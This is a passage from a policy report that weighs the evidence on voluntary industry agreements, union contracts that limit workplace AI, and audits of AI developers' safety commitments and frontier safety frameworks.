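The Nordic figures show how many people an agreement covers, but not what would have happened without it. Researchers have tried to estimate this for several agreements on pollution and factory safety by comparing the results with those of other firms, with a numerical target or with a later law. Agreements with real penalties and outside checks seem to have done better than those without. However, the best-designed study is of an agreement that failed, and the evidence for the successes is much weaker.

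### Responsible Care

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American public blamed the whole chemical industry. In October 1989 the industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care, to which nobody outside the industry was a party. The association made the programme a condition of membership for its roughly 180 firms.

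Members promised to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required, for example, "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. Each company set its own targets and reported its own progress, much as AI developers do under their safety frameworks. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so when King and Lenox (2000) studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

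King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms, using the emissions reports that US factories have to file. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it on how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

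Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly afterwards. A stricter analysis that allowed for fixed differences between firms found no significant effect. But it could estimate the effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and most did neither. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it.

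Differences between members and non-members could still distort the result. The main analysis allowed for members' higher starting emissions, but members may also have reported their emissions more carefully or had fewer cheap improvements left to make. The study also didn't measure accidents, which the programme might have reduced.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. Without this comparison, the industry total would have made Responsible Care look much more successful. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the firms outside it.

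These findings describe the programme's early years. By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that attributed the programme's later improvement partly to the research.

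### The European carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. The three associations' members together sold about 90 percent of the EU's new cars, according to DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*.

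The negotiations are a good example of a legislative threat working. ACEA first offered the equivalent of 169 grams on the test that the final agreement used. The Commission dismissed this as "business as usual" at best. In February 1998 it showed the companies its ideas for a directive, which included fines and sales bans, and within three weeks ACEA offered 140 grams. Milor (2025), in *Beyond Voluntary*, reconstructs this from the industry's archives and concludes that the carmakers accepted the deal reluctantly.

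The deal was still weaker than what legislators wanted. National environment ministers had asked for 120 grams, and the European Parliament had talked of 90. Milor argues that the Commission's industry department used the agreement to keep control of the issue and avoid a vote in Parliament. Environmental groups, which came closest to representing the affected public, had no part in the talks.

ACEA, the European carmakers' association, wrote that its commitment on cars' CO2 was a "complete and sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures" as long as it was honoured. But the target applied to each association's average, so no company was responsible if the average was too high, and the companies avoided reporting individual results to the Commission. In *For once, some good news about car makers and CO2*, an editorial for the campaign group Transport & Environment, Curtis complained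 that there was "no punishment for failure". The Commission could propose a law if the carmakers failed, but that would take years and would treat companies that had tried to meet the target no better than those that hadn't.

The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the results, in grams per kilometre:

| | 2000 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | Target |
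|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European makers | 169.2 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 140 in 2008 |
| Japanese makers | 179.6 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 140 in 2009 |
| Korean makers | 184.2 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 140 in 2009 |

The European makers achieved nearly three-quarters of the promised cut, missing their target by 12 grams. The Japanese and Korean makers came within 3 grams of theirs, partly because the financial crisis changed what people bought.

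An agreement can have an effect even if companies miss its target. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, first offered an average of 169 grams of CO2 per kilometre for 2005, and its members' actual average that year was 160. If 169 was business as usual, the agreement may have reduced emissions. But ACEA had described that offer as far beyond business as usual, and nobody knows what carmakers would have done without the agreement.

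European carmakers cut average CO2 emissions from new cars by about 1.6 grams per kilometre a year between 2000 and 2006, and by 4.9 grams a year over the next three years. In February 2007 the European Commission announced that it would legislate, so the threat of a law may have done more to cut emissions than the carmakers' voluntary promise. The Transport & Environment report *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) also points to record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2, and some governments were paying drivers to scrap old cars.

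The 2009 regulation required an average of 130 grams, phased in by 2015. That meant cutting the average by about 3.4 grams a year from its 2008 level, slightly less than the 3.5 grams a year that the agreement had required from 1995. About 65 percent of the new cars sold in 2009 already emitted less than 130 grams. The regulation differed from the agreement it replaced mainly in giving each manufacturer its own limit, with fines for exceeding it.

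### Norway's NOx Agreement

Norway taxes emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which cause acid rain and damage health. Parliament introduced the tax in 2007, and since 2008 firms have been able to avoid it by joining an agreement between the environment ministry and business organisations, of which there are now 15. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Prolongation of the temporary NOx tax exemption* (2024), a decision by the body that reviews Norwegian state aid, sets out the current terms:

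1. A firm that joins pays no NOx tax. It pays a fee for each kilogram it emits into a fund that the business organisations run.
2. The fund helps pay for members' emission cuts, such as cleaner ship engines.
3. Members' combined emissions must stay below a ceiling, which the parties set for two years at a time.
4. If they exceed the ceiling by more than 3 percent, each member owes 15 percent of the normal tax for every percentage point of the excess. In 2026–27, the last period, any excess triggers the charge.

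At the rates given in *Emission reductions through the Norwegian NOx Fund* (Johnsen, 2016), a shipping company that emitted 50 tonnes of NOx in 2016 would have owed 950,000 kroner in tax outside the agreement and 200,000 kroner as a member. If members now exceeded the agreed emissions limit by 4 percent, the same company would owe 60 percent of the tax, or about 768,000 kroner a year at the 2024 rate.

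This largely solves the problem of outsiders, because a firm that stays out of the agreement pays the full tax. Finansdepartementet's *Avvikle eller videreføre avgift på NOX* (2026), a consultation paper from Norway's finance ministry, forecasts that the tax will raise about 46 million kroner in 2026 and puts the revenue lost to the exemption in 2025 at 1.71 billion kroner. Those figures imply that the agreement covers roughly 97 percent of taxable emissions.

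The penalty is collective, so a member that does nothing is penalized no more per kilogram than one that has cut its emissions. But each member also pays the fund a fee on every kilogram it emits, which gives it some reason to cut. The carmakers' agreement had no equivalent fee.

Members have kept to at least the early ceilings. Their combined emissions for 2018 and 2019 were just under 198,000 tonnes, against a ceiling of 202,510, according to NOx-fondet's *Årsrapport 2019* (2020). In *Evaluering av fritak for betaling av avgift på utslipp av NOX*, an evaluation of the agreement for the environment ministry, Grieg, Bruvoll and colleagues (2024) found that emissions from taxable businesses fell 44 percent, from about 160,000 tonnes in 2007 to about 90,000 in 2022. They attributed much of the fall to the agreements.

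That conclusion depends on an estimate of what firms would have emitted otherwise, because almost no taxable firms stayed outside the agreement. Emissions from road traffic, which neither the tax nor the agreement covers, fell by 58 percent in the ten years to 2024, while those from domestic shipping, which is mostly inside the agreement, fell by 48 percent. Road vehicles are not a fair control group, because they have their own statutory exhaust standards and many Norwegians have switched to electric cars. But the comparison does show that statutes can produce large cuts without an agreement.

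Comparing the agreement with the same tax and no exemption would be more useful for policy. Grieg and colleagues think the current agreement, which has higher fees than earlier versions, cuts emissions more than the tax alone would. They can't say whether the agreements in force from 2008 to 2017 did. They judge a plain tax the best alternative because it would cut emissions more cheaply and bring in about 2 billion kroner a year that the state now forgoes, but Norway has never tried one. The EFTA Surveillance Authority viewed the exemption more favourably, but it relied heavily on information from the Norwegian government, which was seeking its approval for the scheme.

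Norway's NOx agreement came too late to meet the deadline that prompted it. Norway had promised under an international treaty to emit no more than 156,000 tonnes of NOx in 2010, but emitted about 200,000. It got below the limit in 2014. Tveit (2018) notes in *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?* that the tax itself came too late.

The finance ministry is considering ending the tax, possibly from January 2028, because it expects Norway to meet its obligations without it. In *Kvittering på innsendt svar på Høring om avvikling eller videreføring av NOx-avgiften* (2026), the industry federation Norsk Industri asks that, if the tax is to end, the government keep it until 2030 and extend the agreement until then. Without the tax, firms would not gain an exemption by joining the agreement or owe tax if they broke the ceiling.

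### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Unlike the pollution agreements, the Accord was also signed by organisations representing the people at risk.

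The brands promised to require their suppliers to admit independent inspectors and fix the hazards the inspectors found, to help make the repairs affordable, and to stop buying from factories that refused. The Accord published the inspection reports. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, and a court could enforce the award. The unions brought two cases in 2016 and settled both, one for $2.3 million.

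The Accord itself reported that by 2020, when a Bangladeshi body took over its work, factories had repaired about nine in ten of the hazards found in the first inspections. This is good evidence that the parties carried out the agreement, but weaker evidence of how many lives it saved, because large collapses are so rare that a few years without one don't prove much.

A comparison with other factories would also be difficult. The Accord's factories supplied large foreign brands, so many were probably richer and better run than the small subcontractors outside it. The government and a group of North American retailers were inspecting other factories in the same years, so those may have improved too. If a dangerous factory lost its orders and left the scheme, the Accord's record would improve even if the factory stayed open and found other customers.

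### INPO and the nuclear regulator

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It sets standards for running plants and inspects them. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, uses INPO to show that a safety culture can come before safety regulation. That may be true of particular practices, but the operators already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with the power to close a plant.

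King and Lenox report that INPO used that power by twice showing the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. They also discuss Joseph Rees's 1994 study, in which he judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Rees called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and noted that INPO had few members and that government regulation limited competition between them.

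Rees's evidence is a detailed case study without a comparison group. Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, and the regulator tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, so INPO's effect is very hard to separate from the regulator's. Universal membership at least means that the results don't reflect safer firms choosing to join.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use the examples of nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety. Like the electricity companies in nuclear power, frontier developers are few. But they compete much harder than those companies did, and the United States has no AI regulator comparable to the nuclear one for an industry body to call on.

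### Bargaining over the text of a regulation

Before issuing a regulation, US agencies sometimes invite companies, campaign groups and other interested parties to negotiate its text. The final rule binds everyone, so this is a way of filling in the details of a statute. Philip Harter argued in 1982 that negotiation would save time and reduce conflict. The Federalist Society's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* introduces him as the main architect of the 1990 act on negotiated rulemaking.

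Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, examined thirteen years of negotiated rules from all federal agencies and found that negotiation saved no real time and did not reduce lawsuits. Six of the Environmental Protection Agency's twelve negotiated rules ended up in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. Coglianese suggested that negotiation can create new sources of conflict.

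Harter replied that the study had wrongly counted some delays that came after the negotiators had finished, and some lawsuits that were minor or concerned points outside the agreement. Coglianese (2001) answered him at length in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*. The sample was small. If a quarter of the agency's rules went to court, for instance, six or more challenges among twelve rules would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time.

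Comparing negotiated rules with other rules probably favours negotiation, because the 1990 act tells agencies to consider whether the parties are likely to reach agreement before choosing this method. It would therefore be disappointing if negotiated rules were challenged in court as often as other rules. But agencies may also choose negotiation when they expect a dispute, which would bias the comparison against it. Neither lawsuits nor delays show whether the negotiated rules protected people better.

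### What the more successful agreements had in common

| | Cost of a breach | Independent checks | Outside party | Legal pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Expulsion, never used | None | None | General fear of regulation | No faster improvement than non-members |
| Carmakers | None for any one company | Only of association averages | European Commission | Strong threat before signing | European makers missed target by 12 grams |
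| NOx Agreement | Members owe part of the tax | Environment agency checks total emissions | Environment ministry | Tax already in force | Emissions down 44% |
| Bangladesh Accord | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | Published inspections | Unions | Little | About 90% of first hazards repaired |
| INPO | Referral to the regulator | INPO teams, then the regulator | None, but regulator alongside | Regulator could already close plants | Rees judged it highly successful |

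The three more successful agreements all had a penalty that could hurt a member and someone other than that member checking compliance. Because all three had both features, we can't tell from them how well either would work alone. King draws similar conclusions about self-regulation in general, including that effective programmes tend to have outside coercion and impartial checks. Involving an outside party was not enough to make the carmakers' agreement succeed, and the threat of legislation seems to have improved what the carmakers promised more than what they did.

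This pattern is plausible but less certain than the table might suggest. Responsible Care faced a much harder test than the others because King and Lenox used a comparison group. Had they looked only at total emissions, they would have found a fall of nearly 50 percent in ten years, which is better than the 44 percent in fifteen years that counts as a success for Norway. Some of the other successes might also look smaller against a comparison group.

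Almost every eligible firm joined in the Norwegian and INPO cases, so selection of firms can't explain much of the results, but selection of industries might. An industry should be more willing to accept a serious penalty if it expects to meet the terms cheaply, so a strict sanction could partly be a sign that the target was easy to meet. In Norway, the parties lowered the original goal of a 30,000-tonne cut after better data showed that earlier figures had exaggerated ships' emissions, according to AirClim's *Cutting NOx emissions*. The change may have been reasonable, but it shows why meeting a negotiated target is weak evidence on its own. These are also famous cases, and most of the more than 300 national environmental agreements that Milor counts in EU countries by 1997 probably got less attention from researchers.

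The Norwegian tax applies to ships with more than 750 kilowatts of engine power, so comparing ships just above and just below that limit, before and after 2007, may provide a better test of the scheme. This would measure the combined effect of the tax and the agreement. Separating the two effects would require data on similar firms that paid the tax but could not join the agreement.

Two of the three more successful agreements also relied on a statute for their penalties. Norway's firms wanted to avoid a tax, and the nuclear operators had a regulator that could close their plants. The Bangladesh Accord is the best candidate for an exception, since its penalties came from a contract and the brands' buying power. But Bangladesh already had building and labour laws, which government inspectors had failed to enforce. The Accord mostly supplied the missing enforcement, and its own inspectors could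 start from safety standards that engineers had developed over decades.

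## What workers and other affected groups have negotiated about AI

Unions signed the Bangladesh Accord on behalf of factory workers. The nearest equivalents in AI are union contracts in which an employer accepts limits on how it uses AI at work. Most of these employers buy their AI systems, so the contracts bind film studios, newspapers and banks far more often than frontier developers.

### Bargaining over computers in the 1970s

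In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist, to find out how new planning and control systems would affect its members' jobs. Some local branches then negotiated agreements with their employers, and in 1975 the national confederations of unions and employers signed a general data agreement. It required employers to tell workers about planned computer systems early and in plain language, and it allowed workers to elect a "data steward" to handle these matters. Employers kept the final decision. Most of them used computers but did not make them.

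Despite the agreement, employers came under a statute two years later, when Norway's Working Environment Act gave employees similar rights, including a part in planning the systems they worked with. The agreement continued alongside the Act, and later versions became a supplement to the two confederations' basic agreement.

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design, in which workers help to design the software they will use, to Scandinavian union projects of the late 1970s. It proposes reviving the practice for AI, but mostly for systems that organisations build on top of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier developers train. Training one can cost more than a billion dollars, a barrier that the paper argues no community process could realistically overcome. Norwegian metalworkers could argue about a system that their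 factory was still adapting. Workers whose employer subscribes to a chatbot can bargain over how the employer uses it, but not over how it was trained, because the employer had no say in that either.

### Writers, actors and the studios

In September 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first AI terms from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. According to WGA's summary of the contract, *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, must disclose any AI-generated material it gives them, and can't use that material to reduce their credit. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rework, it must treat them as the first writer and can't pay only a rewrite fee. Studios may still generate drafts with AI, but they save much less by doing so.

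The successor contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. WGA (2026) reports that members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456. The contract keeps the 2023 terms and adds one on training. A studio that licenses scripts, or the films made from them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. As WGA describes the clause, it doesn't entitle writers to payment or require their consent. The guild reserves the right to argue that training on writers' work breaks the contract or the law. Arbitrators hear claims of breach.

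SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also went on strike in 2023 and also signed a four-year successor with the AMPTP, lasting until 30 June 2030. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, only 19 percent of members returned a ballot. Much of the contract concerns digital replicas, which are computer-generated versions of a real performer. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets the new terms beside the old ones, and several close gaps in the 2023 text:

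- Studios could digitally alter a performance without fresh consent if the result stayed within what was "scripted". Now only a script that the performer received by the last day of performing the scene counts, so a studio can't rely on one it wrote later.
- Studios could use a replica to dub a performer into another language without asking. For productions that start filming from July 2027, they need consent.
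- Performers had to negotiate their own pay when a studio used a replica that it hadn't made itself. They now get at least the standard day rate.

These changes are good evidence that bargaining adapts well. Two parties who know the trade found and fixed weak points in a three-year-old contract, and they have a set date for doing so again.

Another clause protects the union's bargaining power. A strike works because a studio can't film without actors, but replicas could change that. Under the new contract, a studio can't use a performer's replica during a strike if that use would require the performer's consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without such a rule, actors would lose bargaining power as the technology improved.

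The parties found it harder to agree about "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like people but aren't replicas of anyone. The best known is Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the union was expected to seek a "Tilly Tax", under which a studio using a synthetic would pay into a fund what a human would have earned. Studio sources said the AMPTP wouldn't consider it, because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical.

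Instead, studios agreed that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". A studio that wants to use one must notify the union and bargain. It has to show that the synthetic performer adds value over both a live actor and a digital replica. The comparison with a replica matters because the union expects studios to cite dangerous stunts, which a replica of a paid performer could often do. If the union thinks a studio has broken these terms, it can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed the performer's pay. As with back pay in Sweden, damages limited to the lost pay would do little to deter a studio that expected no challenge.

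The contract does not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to. The studios and the union know far more about film-making than any legislature does, but they too struggled to write a detailed rule for a changing technology and agreed on a procedure instead.

Both contracts bind the studios as users of AI. Some studios belong to groups that build it, such as Amazon, but the actors' contract requires notice of a training licence only when the studio is paid and the licensee is an unaffiliated company. On that wording, a studio that let its parent company train on its films would not have to tell the union. A producer that never signed either contract can also cast a synthetic performer without notifying anyone.

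### A newsroom clause that stopped two products

The NewsGuild, which represents journalists and other news staff in the United States, is part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA). CWA counts 58 NewsGuild contracts with language on AI, which vary a lot in how much they require of employers. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* describes a contract at The New Republic that forbids using generative AI as the primary tool for creating editorial work and rules out AI as a cause of layoffs or lower pay. Ziff Davis, a digital publisher, agreed to label AI-generated content. Technology staff at The New York Times went on strike for eight days and won a committee that discusses generative AI twice a year if the union asks.

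Politico's contract, ratified in 2024, has had the clearest test. It required 60 days' notice of new AI tools that could affect journalists' duties, bargaining in good faith, and human oversight. The company then introduced two products without following these steps. One published live summaries of political events. The other, Report-Builder, wrote branded policy reports for paying subscribers with no editorial review. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* gives the sequence:

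1. The union filed grievances in August 2024.
2. Management didn't resolve them, so the union took the case to arbitration.
3. On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator found that both products had broken the contract.
4. The two sides spent some months negotiating a remedy, and Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back the summaries.

This account comes from the winning side, but the outcome is hard to dispute. A unit of about 225 journalists got a company to withdraw two products. No safety framework has given an outside party that power. The agreement also helped readers, who weren't party to it but had been shown errors by both products. But the ruling took 15 months, and Report-Builder was still available when the parties settled. That delay may be tolerable for a tool that produces faulty policy reports, but it would be much too long for a model that could help someone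 carry out an attack.

Elsewhere, employers have refused to make commitments. Tyson Evans, an executive at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, told CJR that it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up" to make guarantees in a multiyear contract. Poynter (2026) reports that AI became a major sticking point in ProPublica's negotiations. Evans's concern is reasonable for fixed rules, which may look silly or harmful by the time a contract expires. It is a weaker reason to refuse a duty like Politico's to give notice and bargain, because that duty doesn't require anyone to predict what the tools will do.

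The New York Times was still in dispute with its journalists over AI protections in September 2026, when staff planned a protest outside its 175th anniversary gala (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*). But staff at The Philadelphia Inquirer approved a three-year contract with limits on AI (Editor and Publisher, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*).

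Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, says that the only meaningful limits on workplace AI are coming from collective bargaining. That may be nearly true for unionized workers while Congress fails to act. But Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that nearly 90 percent of the American workforce, about 130 million people, has no union representation. Collective agreements cover most non-union workers in Sweden, whereas American newsroom contracts mostly apply only to the workplace that signed them.

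### European agreements

European unions have negotiated over AI in more industries, but counts of their agreements measure different things. The first four rows below come from *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), an overview by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions. The last two come from OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements*.

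| Place or collection | Count |
|---|---|
| Service unions in 32 countries, 2024 survey | 20% had an agreement addressing AI; 42% reported discussions or negotiations |
| France, 2024 study | 242 company agreements mentioning AI, from 160 organisations |
| Germany, 2024 study | 8 examples of agreements with AI clauses |
| Spain, 2023 | 110 of 1,773 agreements regulated new technologies of any kind |
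| UNI Europa database of AI and algorithmic management | 23 agreements from around the world |
| Public Services International bargaining hub | More than 500 clauses on all aspects of digital work |

The difference between the French and German findings does not necessarily mean that France has protected its workers better, because the French study searched the text of company agreements for mentions of AI, while the German one collected examples. A mention can also do very little to protect workers. In Ireland's public service agreement for 2024 to 2026, unions accepted that national competitiveness depended partly on how well the country adapted to AI, and promised to cooperate with its introduction.

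Denmark has one of the more demanding agreements. In 2024 Hilfr, a platform for booking cleaners, signed a new contract with 3F, the country's largest union. All its cleaners became employees. Hilfr accepted full responsibility for its algorithms' decisions, such as who gets which job, and must explain and justify them. A cleaner who thinks a decision was unfair can challenge it through Denmark's ordinary labour dispute system. The platform also links to a "digital clubhouse" on the union's site, where cleaners can elect representatives and talk without the employer watching. Because the cleaners work alone in strangers' homes and have no shared workplace, the clubhouse may do as much for enforcement as the rights themselves.

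In Germany, companies often settle AI questions with their works councils. Deutsche Telekom and its group works council signed an AI manifesto stating that AI systems must not harm employees' safety, health or fundamental rights. IBM's works council has an agreement on introducing, running and expanding IT systems, including AI. IBM also builds AI models, but the agreement concerns the systems its own staff work with.

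Some older agreements already cover AI. Since 1983, a Belgian collective agreement has required employers to give written information before investing in new technology with serious consequences for staff, and to consult staff representatives about jobs, health and training. Like Norway's data agreement, it has lasted because it regulates how employers introduce technology without specifying which technology.

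### Nordic employers, unions and EU law

In an October 2024 article, Ilsøe, Larsen and colleagues studied how unions and employers in Denmark and Sweden had responded to AI. *Social Partner Responses to AI in Denmark and Sweden* (2024), a summary from FAOS, a research centre at the University of Copenhagen, reports that both sides in both countries were sceptical of legislation and preferred collective agreements or three-way negotiations with the government. The unions worried mainly about job losses and the employers about retraining, but neither wanted the EU to settle the matter. Swedish critics particularly disliked the EU's directive on platform work.

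This shows what the parties want, but not whether they have done it or whether it worked. Hedin, Fredriksson and Brunell (2026) reviewed 1,280 research abstracts and interviewed experts for the Nordic Council of Ministers. Their report, *The impact of AI on working life*, lists as an open question whether Nordic bargaining institutions are being used on AI at all, and with what results for workers. The Hilfr agreement proves that these institutions can be used on AI, but nobody yet seems to know how often they are.

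The Nordic employer confederations oppose new EU rules on AI at work in their *Nordic Employers Joint Position Paper*, and say that non-binding recommendations would be enough to clarify the existing rules. They argue that a single set of rules can't suit employees whose preferences differ so much, and that new rules would burden small firms most. They want unions and employers to deal with AI through dialogue, mainly at company level.

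The employers' argument depends on statutes. They can say that AI at work is "already thoroughly regulated" because the EU's data protection law restricts what they do with employees' data, the AI Act sets requirements for systems used for hiring, dismissal and promotion, and other EU laws require them to consult staff. They defend agreements as a way to fill in the details of these laws, and the paper gives no reason to think that agreements would be enough without the laws.

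Like the employers, UNI Europa thinks legislation is too slow, and it says in IPS Journal that bargaining can deal with new systems almost as they arrive. It also says that the AI Act doesn't regulate AI's effects in the workplace, which is an overstatement, because the Act has rules on AI in hiring and dismissal. Unlike the employers, it concludes that the EU should promote collective bargaining and, "where necessary", require it, for example by making public contracts and investment support depend on it. European unions are also calling for rules that directly govern AI at work.

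Unions and employers also disagree about the level at which to negotiate. Eurofound reports that unions in Luxembourg proposed a national agreement on AI covering all industries, and that one union federation believes employers would rather negotiate company by company. Company agreements can fit a particular system better, but they leave out every firm where nobody negotiates for employees. Judging by the Swedish figures, those are mostly small firms and technology firms.

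### Dealing with developers directly

News publishers have more direct dealings with AI developers than most unions do. Large publishers such as the Associated Press, Axel Springer and Le Monde have licensed their content to AI companies. A former Google executive told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a few more. These licences bind the developer as a customer paying for certain uses of the publisher's articles, and the public is not a party to them.

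Danish publishers tried to solve the problem of weak individual bargaining by bargaining collectively. Since 2021 a single organisation, DPCMO, has represented almost all of the country's news industry, including the public broadcaster. It reached interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines over the snippets they display, but it has no deal with OpenAI. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, says OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained their models on Danish journalism but refuse to pay. When DPCMO proposed mediation or arbitration, many technology companies declined, since both were voluntary. In February 2026 DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI.

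Danish publishers are about as united as a group can be, with nearly all of them represented, but that hasn't been enough to get OpenAI to negotiate. OpenAI already had their articles, so it had little reason to sign, and what the publishers can demand depends largely on how a court rules on copyright. Their position might improve if developers come to need a steady supply of new reporting, or if the lawsuit succeeds.

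The Hollywood writers' guild has also turned to courts and legislatures, because its contract with the studios can't bind the companies that train models on scripts without a licence. In October 2026 it filed briefs supporting The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. It has also endorsed bills that would make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The guild is one of the most successful bargainers over AI, and it still wants statutes, at least for companies it can't strike against.

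Microsoft is the main example of a large AI developer that has signed agreements with unions. It agreed with the Communications Workers of America on principles for using AI at work, beginning with staff at its video game subsidiary ZeniMax. Contracts for other unionised Microsoft employees require the company to notify the union when introducing AI affects their work. In December 2023 Microsoft also announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. It promised to share information about AI trends, take workers' views into account in developing the technology, and stay neutral on union organising. The promise about development goes further than anything in the newsroom contracts, but it does not give workers a right to refuse.

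Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy organisation, got the frontier developer OpenAI to negotiate even though it had no labour or content to withhold. Each had proposed a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. Common Sense could take its own proposal to the voters, which is the kind of threat that should produce concessions under Segerson and Miceli's model. In January 2026 the two sides merged their measures, so their agreement was the text of a proposed law.

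### Risks to the public

The published terms of these agreements cover pay, credit, consent, job security, accuracy and, in California, children. None limits how dangerous a model a developer may release, or gives anyone outside the company the right to stop a release. This is roughly what one would expect when unions bargain for their own members.

Unions need not limit themselves to such subjects. Politico's journalists bargained over accuracy, which matters to readers at least as much as to staff, and a developer's own researchers could try to bargain over safety testing. They would have the expertise and the leverage, but the value of their own shares would depend on their employer's success. They would also have to define a breach clearly enough for an arbitrator to recognise it.

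The existing clauses would do little here even at an AI developer. Microsoft has to notify a union only when AI affects the work of employees the union represents. If Microsoft trained a model that could help someone build a weapon, the ZeniMax union would have no right to be told unless the model also affected its members' work.

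## Audits of AI companies' own safety frameworks

Outside the few places with a statute, the public depends on developers' own promises to limit the danger from their models. Some researchers have looked for evidence that companies kept their promises, and others have graded the commitments in the companies' documents. Most companies did poorly, although the graders saw little beyond what the companies chose to disclose.

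### Evidence on the 2023 White House commitments

The eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 were often vague. For example, companies promised to advance privacy and protect children without defining what would count. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point on a question if, by the end of 2024, it had itself published evidence of doing what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

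OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The average was 53.3 percent. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They had promised cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. Eleven of the 16 companies published no adequate evidence of any of these, and the average score was about 17 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the average can't exceed 20.8 percent if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Some of the zeros are not very worrying, because a company that mostly builds on other developers' models has few weights of its own to guard, and one with good security has a reason not to describe it in detail. But OpenAI, Anthropic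 and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so some disclosure is possible.

The first seven companies to sign the commitments, in July 2023, averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. Six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, and had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, so being a large developer probably mattered more than signing early.

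A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which it would also have a marketing reason to do. The White House did not set up a system to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future ones require companies to report what they did differently as a result.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

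In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the text of the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. They did the research at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Their 65 criteria come from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving firm promises ("we will") higher scores than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

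Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. No framework reached 25 percent on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk the company would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent.

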